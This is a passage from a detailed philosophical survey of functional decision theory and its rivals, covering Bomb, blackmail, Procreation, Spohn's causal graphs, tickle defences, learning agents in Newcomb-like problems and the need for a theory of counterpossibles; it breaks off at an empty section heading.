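Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that followers of both CDT and EDT, if warned of a transparent-box problem, would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. They say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. A follower of FDT gets the benefit of binding without the foresight it takes or the money it may cost. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that using a correct decision theory should be rational by its own standard, whereas by CDT's standard its followers should stop using it before future problems of this kind.

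A causal decision theorist can accept everything here except the inference that, because she should bind herself in advance to leave the $1,000, she should also choose to leave it once she sees a full box. Binding herself in advance affects the forecast, as with the earlier commitment to one-box, but leaving the $1,000 after seeing the full box only loses her that money. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce, like Burgess, accepts this inconsistency over time as rational.

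The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents Derek Parfit's objections. Suppose a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. It would then be in your interest to become irrational, but the foolish things you did afterwards would still be irrational.

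A defender of FDT can reply that the demon is unfair because it punishes people for how they think. But then the step from "I should bind myself to do this" to "I should do this" is safe only in fair problems, so the precommitment argument relies on the same disputed notion of fairness as the argument from payoffs.

CDT's position is still uncomfortable. If a follower of CDT is dying in the desert and can't bind herself to pay the driver for a rescue, the driver leaves her there. She has to regard this as a misfortune that rational people suffer.

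### The value of information

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT breaks this rule when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor can also foresee whether the agent will wear a blindfold. With the blindfold on, a follower of EDT one-boxes and expects $990,000. If she looks, she takes both boxes and expects only $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what the boxes contain. A follower of FDT gains nothing from the blindfold because she leaves the $1,000 whether or not she can see inside the boxes.

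This argument counts against EDT much more than against CDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she loses nothing by looking in this problem.

It isn't decisive against EDT either. The rule is plausible when information only helps the agent choose, but less plausible when other people treat her differently for having it, as a robber does with someone who knows the combination of a safe. The predictor fills the box according to what the agent would do with the information, so learning it does more than help her choose.

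Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that these two arguments get their force from the argument from payoffs. If blinding or binding oneself produced more utility, they would plausibly recommend it.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to a note, it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

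CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb.

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the real agent could plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor would then forecast Left and leave the box empty, so the plan would almost always cost nothing. A version of the problem in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* fixes this by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the bomb. Let D be the cost to her of burning to death, in dollars, and suppose she takes Left whenever it is empty. Her expected losses, calculated in advance, are then

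- almost exactly $100 if she would take Right on seeing a bomb;
- D / 10²⁴ if she would take Left on seeing a bomb.

FDT recommends Left unless D is more than $10²⁶. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, as in the earlier examples, the expected cost of taking Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. The agent can see the bomb, so she knows that going left will kill her and going right will cost her only $100. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would also work, in case no one should ever be completely certain of what they see.

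Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replies in a comment on MacAskill's post that anyone who states a decision problem should specify a reliable way of putting agents into it. The procedure in Bomb almost never puts a bomb in front of someone who would take Left. Demski judges the agent's policy over everything the procedure might do, weighted by the probabilities stated in the problem. By that measure, taking Left is the best policy.

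MacAskill doubts that evaluating choices in advance can be right in general. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and preferred hummus. He says that by his original probabilities, he should still choose avocado. Demski answers that even by those probabilities, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was the better policy. This seems right, and it shows that an agent can judge policies in advance and still use evidence. Judging policies this way gives unusual advice only when something outside the agent depends on how she would respond to the evidence.

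But the agent in Bomb already knows which outcome the procedure produced, so why should she give up her life for the sake of outcomes that didn't happen? Schwarz makes the same complaint about paying a blackmailer. Once the threat has arrived, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A defender of FDT answered that the person facing the threat may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

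The defender's answer makes more sense if the predictor's simulation is conscious and also sees a bomb. An agent who would take Left and who sees a bomb is then almost certainly the simulation, and no real bomb will go off. But this reasoning doesn't apply if the predictor works out her choice by proof, because then there is no simulated person she could be.

I think Bomb shows that FDT can recommend an act that the agent knows will be disastrous for her. But the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if used to reject that recommendation, also rules out paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent knows when she reaches the city that paying costs her $1,000 and keeping the money costs her nothing. Anyone who would pay the driver but wouldn't take the bomb needs a reason that applies only to the driver, such as gratitude or honesty.

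### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz published his criticisms in 2018 after refereeing the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He denies that FDT's followers plainly do better. Among people who have already received a blackmail threat, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Among people looking at transparent boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more than they would have by taking only the second, whether it is full or empty. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts the threats they avoid and the full boxes they find.

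In Schwarz's example, a single payment of $1 would save the victim from ruin. One reader objected that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer were unreliable enough. By the same calculation as in the earlier blackmail problem, if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT refuses only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. Schwarz accepts the general point, but replies that his objection needs only a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

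He and another reader also work out a more ordinary case. On Monday, Alice pays Fred for walking her dog. She has read about FDT and realized that it would recommend that Fred return $9 if she asked for it on Friday. This amuses her so much that she gives him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have given him. On Friday she asks for the $9, and Fred believes her story. Under FDT, the choice is between keeping $11 after returning the money and having received only $10, so FDT recommends returning it, even though Fred already has the $20 and nobody is threatening him.

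His most distinctive example is *Procreation*. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a significant chance that he would never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having the child.

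Suppose, for illustration, that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0. Suppose also that his father would have remained childless with probability one half if FDT had recommended it. The two outputs are then worth

- "have a child": 60;
- "don't": ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

But he already exists, so if he doesn't have a child he will certainly get 100.

Readers objected that the story leads to a regress. If the father really faced the same choice, his existence must have depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back to an ancestor for whom the argument fails. Schwarz answers that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Another reader called the comparison with CDT unfair, because a follower of CDT isn't risking his existence. That is true if we use FDT's suppositions to work out the payoffs. The son who follows CDT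 has the happier life if both sons' fathers followed FDT, but he may not exist if each father reasoned as his son does. This is the same disagreement that Erica and Chloe have about the boxes.

In blackmail and Bomb, the agent's own disposition affects how others treat her. Procreation differs because nobody has predicted the son, and his disposition never benefited him. FDT counts the father's choice only because the father used the same theory. An agent can therefore suffer for following FDT without belonging to a type that does well by being predictable.

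Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of refusing blackmail and cooperating with a twin by changing what the agent cares about. If the victim would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. If each twin cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, CDT recommends cooperating. A reader replied that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. That is a reasonable complaint about a theory of choice, though it matters less to someone who only wants an agent that does well. Schwarz's agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in the real world.

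### The best act, policy or algorithm

Much of this dispute comes from using one word, "best", for answers to different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for right acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but someone who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than someone who follows good rules of thumb. It also matters whether we evaluate a policy for one kind of situation or an entire algorithm that somebody has to build. The answers can differ:

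| | Best act now | Best policy, judged in advance | Best algorithm to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, with the bomb in view | Take Right | Take Left | One that takes Left, if the predictor has yet to simulate it |
| A blackmail letter has arrived | Pay | Refuse, if the blackmailer is reliable | One that refuses, if blackmailers can tell |
| Procreation | Don't have the child | Have the child, if the father's choice varies with the policy | One that doesn't, since the father has already chosen |

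Even the column for the best act depends on which decision theory one accepts. EDT and CDT agree about these cases because the agent already knows the outcome of each act, but they disagree about the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, policies, characters and anything else we want to evaluate. On this view, if other people can tell what sort of person you are, it can be right to be a cooperative person even though defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma. This accounts for many of the advantages Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT without treating the cooperative act as rational. They would object that a theory of rational choice should not advise people to become someone who doesn't follow it. MacAskill sees no conflict, because a disposition can be rational to have even if it leads to irrational acts.

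Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also thinks a real person would do best with a collection of rough rules, because no human brain could do the calculations these theories require.

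A causal decision theorist choosing which decision algorithm to build doesn't arrive at FDT either. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent following CDT should change how she handles future Newcomb-like problems but keep using CDT in any that are already under way. She would then one-box if a predictor examined her after the change, but two-box if it had examined her before it.

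## Whether other theories can do without logical dependence

FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but its reasoning requires the agent to suppose that an algorithm returns an output it does not return. There would be much less reason to accept that supposition if another theory could reach both verdicts from causes, evidence or experience.

### The decision as a cause of the prediction

Causal decision theorists usually draw one node for what the agent does, but Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, draws two. The first is the agent's decision, a state of mind made up of her beliefs, desires and resulting intention, and the second is the act that this state later causes. Spohn had been a firm two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the usual excuse for two-boxers' poverty "self-pitying", and he now thinks that CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

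Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the money depends only on the scan. At noon she will have no reason to drink, so if she expects to reconsider then, it seems she can't form the intention. Spohn replies that really deciding before midnight includes refusing to reconsider. Such a decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. She should decide to drink, because she would then get $10,000 and some sickness rather than neither.

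In Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision likewise has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. A different decision would change both by ordinary causation, so deciding to one-box has the higher expected payoff.

Spohn also explains how this graph relates to the usual one, which has no decision node. Deleting a common cause from a graph leaves its two effects correlated, so an arrow has to join them. This arrow would normally run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But an agent who intervenes on her act cuts every arrow into it, which would remove the correlation from her calculation. Spohn therefore runs the arrow from the act to the prediction. Although this arrow points backwards in time, it represents only that the decision caused both.

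Spohn reaches a different verdict about smoking. He holds that if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, the agent should smoke. She should abstain only if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. His version of CDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, and every arrow in his full graphs is causal.

Timing is the difficulty for Spohn's account, because in most versions of Newcomb's problem the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, so a decision she makes then cannot cause the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to her. Similarly, people who have never considered whether there are polar bears in Africa already believe that there are none. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

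It is a serious weakness, because his graph doesn't help an agent who finds no such commitment in herself. Her decision comes after the prediction, so CDT again recommends two-boxing. The graph also doesn't cover a psychological twin who came to reason like her independently, because no state of her mind causes the twin's choice.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. FDT's graphs add a non-causal link too, so this approach still needs an explanation of such links.

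### Evidence the agent already has

EDT already recommends one-boxing, so its defenders only need to explain why the agent should smoke. According to the tickle defence, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that a craving affects 90% of people with it and 10% of people without it. With or without the lesion, 80% of people who have a craving smoke, compared with 10% of people who don't. About 81% of smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 25% of non-smokers. But an agent who notices a craving should be 90% sure that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends it.

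According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Ahmed endorses this defence. He also defends plain EDT. If the agent can't notice anything beforehand that reveals the prediction, her choice is still evidence about the box, and she should one-box. This gives the same two verdicts as FDT using only conditional probabilities.

Ahmed's position is the most serious rival to FDT, but it has drawbacks. If the lesion affected how people decide without causing a noticeable craving, EDT would recommend abstaining. EDT also recommends paying in XOR blackmail and one-boxing in Neal's impersonal problem, where two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer.

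The tickle defence can also support two-boxing, which is more than a one-boxer wants from it. As Spohn recounts, Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that any common cause of the prediction and the act must work through the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. If she is fully aware of these, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. On this version of EDT, she therefore smokes and two-boxes.

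Whether Eells is right depends on how much the agent knows before she chooses. She may know all her beliefs and desires without having worked out what they imply she should do. A predictor who has already worked this out knows something she doesn't, so her choice can still give her evidence about what is in the box. If she also knows her final intention, her choice gives her no further evidence, but by then she has finished deliberating. An evidentialist can therefore still defend one-boxing by saying that the agent is uncertain about the result of her own reasoning. For an agent who knows exactly how she reasons, this is logical uncertainty, though she doesn't need to imagine her algorithm returning a false result.

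Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, proposed a different amendment, on which an agent should choose only a *ratifiable* act, meaning one that would still look best once she had decided on it. Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions, and a last-minute slip between decision and act is no further evidence about the forecast. Then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever she has decided, as in the comparison that Gallow's Chloe makes, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Smoking is ratifiable too, since the extra pleasure makes it better whatever she has decided. Jeffrey's amendment therefore allows smoking but rules out one-boxing. Spohn notes that Jeffrey changed his mind several times.

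### Commitments the agent would have made

CDT and FDT both recommend committing to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast. Another approach adds the principle that an agent should do now whatever she would have wanted to commit to earlier. Following it would get her the million without any appeal to logical dependence.

David Gauthier originally claimed that it is rational to act on any disposition worth having, and Parfit objected with the case of the demon. In 1994 Gauthier defended a narrower test, which says that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it. A rescued hitchhiker passes the test when she pays the driver, because without her plan to pay she would still be in the desert. An agent who sees a live bomb in the Left box would fail the test by going left, because her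 plan would kill her, whereas without it she would have lost only $100.

Gauthier's test gives critics of FDT a principled reason to pay the driver but not take the bomb. However, other people can foresee when an agent who follows the test will abandon a plan. Suppose she plans to refuse blackmail and a letter arrives anyway. Refusing would then leave her worse off than if she had never adopted the plan, so by the test she should pay. Her plan therefore won't deter a blackmailer who understands this.

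Christopher Meacham (2010) considers a stricter rule, under which the agent does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the outset, given her initial beliefs. She does this even if she never had a chance to bind herself, and even if the plan has turned out badly. If she uses CDT to evaluate the imagined commitment, she one-boxes and smokes, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's precommitment test. She refuses to pay in XOR blackmail because refusing has the lower expected loss, judged at the outset.

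These are FDT's verdicts, reached without supposing that an algorithm returns something other than its actual output. But the rule's defenders need to explain why a commitment the agent never made should guide her now. The rule's advice also depends on when the outset is. If her twin already exists at the outset, a commitment to cooperate cannot affect the twin, so she defects. Moving the outset back helps if the two share an origin that the commitment could have influenced, but not if the twin is from an unrelated species that arrived at the same way of reasoning.

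### Players who foresee one another

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) applies naturally to two such twins. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best while the other's is held fixed. Fourny instead assumes that each player would have predicted the other correctly whatever either had chosen, and that both would still have been rational.

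The solution comes from repeatedly eliminating outcomes. One finds the highest payoff each player can guarantee whatever the other does, and discards any outcome that gives either player less than her guarantee. One then recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and her partner 0. Defecting guarantees 1, which eliminates the outcomes where someone gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection, so both cooperate.

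The method doesn't require the players to be alike. One of Fourny's examples has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is (F, C), which pays 5 and 6. In the elimination procedure, the row player can initially guarantee 5 and the column player 3, so only the outcomes paying (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) survive. The row player can now guarantee 6 with D, and the column player 8 with A, so only the outcome (D, A) remains. Both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium.

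Fourny proves that, in games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes, there is at most one solution, and no other outcome is better for both players than that solution. But some games have no solution. Suppose two players get 4 and 3 if they coordinate on one plan, 3 and 4 if they coordinate on another, and either 1 each or 2 each if they fail to coordinate. The procedure first eliminates the outcome that pays 1 each. Each player's favourite plan then guarantees her 4. No outcome pays both players 4, so the procedure eliminates all the remaining outcomes.

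In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Fourny compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, because he stipulates that the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. He says that Newcomb's problem is underspecified because its description doesn't state whether this is so. His assumptions concern people predicting each other, so they don't settle what to do in a lesion case either. The theory usefully describes what follows when choices depend on each other in this way, but it cannot replace an explanation of why they do.

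### Choosing a theory for a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander tries to express the dispute entirely in causal terms. He complains that philosophers often claim one theory performs better than another without defining performance. In his model, each variable is a function of its causes and of a random term that stands for every other influence on it. An agent is one complete set of values for these random terms, which determines what happens to her and what would happen if somebody set a variable by hand.

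Sjölander uses U(a) for the utility that would result from setting the act A to a. The theories then recommend the act that maximises the following quantities, according to the agent's own model of the world:

- EDT: E(U | A = a), the average utility of people who do a.
- CDT: E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a.
- Personal decision theory (PDT), his proposal: the utility that this particular agent would get from a.

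Suppose smoking would raise utility from 0 to 1 for 60% of people and lower it from 1 to 0 for everyone else. If they all follow CDT and know these figures, they all smoke, and their average utility is 0.6. If they all follow PDT, only those who benefit smoke, and the average is 1.

PDT has this advantage only if each of its followers knows how smoking would affect her personally. Many causal decision theorists would also say that they never meant an agent to ignore what she knows about herself. Sjölander suspects that some of them already had the personal version in mind.

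He measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it. He proves that PDT is best by this measure if agents' models are correct and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under the same conditions, CDT does at least as well as EDT.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because the predictor may be able to detect an agent's theory, for instance from her eye movements or brain activity. In Sjölander's graph, the agent's theory has an arrow to the prediction, but her act does not. CDT and PDT recommend two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT then produces a higher average utility if

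Δ < x / z,

where x is the visible sum and z is the possible prize. At the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.001. With Δ = 0, followers of CDT are $1,000 richer on average; with Δ = 1, followers of EDT are $999,000 richer.

The earlier calculation for FDT had the same threshold, but it applied to the probability that the predictor correctly computes the agent's algorithm. Sjölander's Δ is a causal effect that an experimenter could in principle measure by teaching people different theories. Without reference to logic, it also distinguishes a predictor who responds to how people decide from one who goes only by their nationality.

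Sjölander also allows theories that randomise. Suppose a predictor runs two independent simulations and forecasts two-boxing only if both simulated agents two-box. If a theory recommends two-boxing with probability p, the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p². The best p is 0.0005, which is worth only 25 cents more than always one-boxing.

Sjölander's model gives a causal account of when one-boxers do better, but what a policy-maker should teach is a different question from what an agent should do in front of the boxes. When Δ is large, the policy-maker should promote a theory that recommends one-boxing, but a follower of PDT, Sjölander's own theory, still takes both boxes. His analysis also leaves out the twin case, because it covers only agents who act independently.

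### What learning agents do

A reinforcement learner starts without any of these theories. It tries acts, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the acts that earn high rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts each act with fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is accurate enough, one-boxing earns a higher average reward, so the learner comes to one-box.

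The result changes if the predictor responds to the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box can hold 10 units and the visible box holds 5. The learner one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The average rewards are

- 10p when it one-boxes;
- 10p + 5 when it two-boxes;
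- 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

The best policy is therefore to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a common kind of learner keeps a separate estimate of what each act earns. At any given p, two-boxing earns 5 more, so the learner moves towards two-boxing and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. This assumes that the learner increasingly picks the act with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate. A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more. Other learners never settle on a policy. In a symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always takes the act it currently rates highest can't settle on that.

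A learner can avoid the two-boxing trap by comparing policies instead of acts. It could one-box with probability 0.1 for several hundred rounds, then with probability 0.9 for several hundred more. In this version of Newcomb's problem, its average rewards would be about 5.5 and 9.5. It could infer that rewards rise with the probability of one-boxing and try one-boxing every time. It would have learned how its reward varies with its policy without representing the predictor's program or asking what would follow if a computation had a different result. The same procedure would lead it to smoke in a repeated smoking lesion problem, because changing its policy would not change how often it had the lesion.

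Programmers can build environments that respond to a policy in this way. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that contain a copy of the learner and use it to work out how the learner would behave in other circumstances. One environment uses the copy to test what the learner would do if all its past rewards had been zero. One-boxing is optimal when Newcomb's problem takes this form.

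In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that compares policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. Such an agent can keep a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst case. In the Newcomb experiment, the visible box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If α is the predictor's accuracy and p the agent's probability of one-boxing, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

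p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's expected reward is therefore

11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11).

The expected payoff increases with p when α is above 0.55, the threshold that Neal's formula gives for these payoffs. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing $2. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing above the threshold and two-boxing below it.

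Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say that it had nothing to learn. Its caution about worst cases also made no difference, because it already knew the environment. Any agent that maximised the expression above over p would have one-boxed. The experiment shows that a program can calculate the right policy once it knows how the predictor responds to each policy.

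The paper's evidence for robustness comes from other experiments. In one, an agent chooses between two options that give a reward of 1 unit with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000 units. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% were, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse, with a median shortfall of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. These results concern mistaken beliefs about risk, so they aren't evidence about logical dependence.

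A learner's behaviour also depends on who calculates its reward. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that seeks a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's choice. In some situations, the overseer's decision theory describes the agent's behaviour better than the agent's own. So a learner's one-boxing doesn't show which theory of rational choice is correct.

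### The cases that remain

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion alone do not show that a decision theory needs logical dependence. Two more cases, XOR blackmail and a twin whose reasoning developed independently, further distinguish the theories. The table shows how each theory handles all four cases. "Early commitment" means doing what the agent would have wanted to commit herself to at the start.

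| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Independent twin | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spohn's CDT | One-box, if committed in time | Smoke | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT with the tickle defence, as Ahmed uses it | One-box | Smoke, if she notices a craving | Cooperate | Pay |
| Early commitment, judged by CDT | One-box | Smoke | Defect | Refuse |
| Early commitment, judged by EDT | One-box | Smoke, if the lesion doesn't affect her policy | Cooperate | Refuse |
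| FDT | One-box | Smoke | Cooperate | Refuse |

An agent who uses EDT to judge early commitments resembles a follower of updateless decision theory. She treats her policy as evidence about the twin's policy and cooperates. She also refuses to pay the blackmailer, because she evaluates refusal before any letter arrives. She can therefore match FDT in all four cases without asking what a false mathematical statement would imply.

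The two theories differ if the lesion affects how people choose policies and has no other detectable sign. Choosing to smoke is then evidence of cancer, so the evidential agent abstains. An FDT agent smokes, provided her graph has no arrow from her algorithm's output to the cancer. Smoking seems the better verdict, but it assumes that the lesion affects her reasoning without performing part of it. MacAskill's gradual series of cases makes that assumption hard to take for granted.

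An agent who can predict herself faces a more serious problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers agents that are part of the world they reason about. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal agent who knows her own source code should already know what she will do. EDT then cannot evaluate her other options, since they have probability zero. If she faces the problem only once, she can't learn from trying different policies. She might still be able to evaluate her options if she is uncertain about her own output, but *Embedded Agency* warns that even agents who are not logically omniscient may come to know their own actions before they act.

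CDT can evaluate the options of an agent who knows what she will do by intervening on her act. But this intervention doesn't change the other party's response, even if that party is a predictor program that has read her source code or a player that is an independently built copy of her. One proposal in *Embedded Agency* is to treat exact copies as fully under the agent's "logical control". This works for exact copies, but the world may also contain things that only approximately resemble her, and the proposal doesn't determine how much control she has over those.

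Logical dependence is therefore most useful in a one-off problem where the agent knows her own program, and something that her decision doesn't cause has computed or deduced the same result. She needs to know what would follow if her program returned an output that it provably doesn't return, and she can't learn this from that output's causal effects or from her past experience.

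## What a formal account of logical dependence must supply

In the examples where FDT gave an answer, a person had already decided what would follow from a different output and drawn the arrows to match. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who is part of her own environment needs a general theory of *counterpossibles*, counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible. With such a theory she could draw the arrows herself. According to Soares and Levinstein, FDT requires these counterfactuals to be non-trivial. The cases so far suggest further requirements. In the examples below, the agent is a program that returns "one-box", and an observer with enough time could prove that it does.

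1. The account must give informative answers when the "if" part is impossible. It fails if "the opaque box would be empty if the program returned 'two-box'" and "the opaque box would be full if the program returned 'two-box'" both come out true.
2. It must find every place where someone or something computes the algorithm. An account that searches for exact copies of the agent's code fails if the predictor has translated the code into another programming language.
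3. It must separate predictors from mere correlates. Suppose somebody has written a program whose only instruction is to return "one-box". Its output provably equals the agent's, so an account that looks only for provably equal outputs would wrongly imply that this program depends on her decision.
4. It must allow partial dependence. A predictor might run last year's version of the agent's program, which agrees with the current version on 99 problems out of 100. An account that recognises only exact equivalence treats this predictor like one who goes by nationality.
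5. It must stay stable when the agent reasons about herself. It fails if becoming sure that she will take $5 instead of $10 can lead her to conclude that taking the $10 would be disastrous, a trap that decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem.
6. An agent with limited computing power must be able to use it. If she has to simulate the predictor in full, and the predictor contains a full model of her, she must simulate herself simulating the predictor, and so on until her memory runs out.

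The last test can wait, because Soares and Fallenstein first want to define the process that identifies the best decision, even if nobody could ever run it. Such a definition would show that we understand the problem. Failing the first test is much worse, because the agent then has nothing to compare.

### Why every counterpossible comes out true

Counterfactuals normally work well when the "if" part is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after saying that Bob never danced, a speaker can naturally add "If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced", but not "If Bob danced, Leland danced". So it isn't in itself a problem that an agent supposes an output she knows her algorithm won't return.

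The problem comes from how the standard theory, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed, handles impossibility. On this theory, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. To evaluate the sentence about Bob, we look at the worlds most like ours where he danced and check whether Leland danced there too. If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true and C is false, so the counterfactual counts as true whatever C is. Logicians likewise count "All of Ann's sisters are doctors" as true if Ann has no sisters.

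Suppose an agent's algorithm returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, and she uses Gibbard and Harper's formula to evaluate the other output. Every counterfactual about that output is certainly true, so each of the four possible payoffs gets a probability of 1. The value of two-boxing is then

$0 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $2,002,000,

which is more than the problem can pay. It would be higher still if she listed a fifth conceivable payoff. If her algorithm returned "two-box" instead, one-boxing would get the same inflated value. The formula therefore always favours the option that the algorithm doesn't return, and no output can satisfy a rule that tells her to return the option with the highest value.

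A similar difficulty arises without possible worlds if an agent adds the supposition to ordinary arithmetic and reasons from there. Since 6288 + 1048 is 7336, supposing that it is 3159 implies that 7336 = 3159. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0. Dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a full box would hold the same amount as an empty one.

An account must therefore block some of these deductions, and it isn't obvious which. Some participants in online discussions of FDT have argued that its followers should treat the axioms of arithmetic as beyond their control, just as followers of CDT treat the past and the laws of nature. One answer is that the axioms are beyond the agent's control, but what they imply about her algorithm depends on what that algorithm is. This doesn't help much, because the axioms and the text of her program together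 determine its output, so she can derive a contradiction if she holds both fixed and supposes a different output.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the missing theory and FDT's counterintuitive verdicts as separate challenges. They are independent, because someone who is happy to leave the $1,000 in a transparent box still needs to know what makes it true that the other box would have been empty if they had taken the money. Logicians can make some counterpossibles false by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, but then they need a rule for which impossible worlds most resemble ours.

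### Supposing a different algorithm

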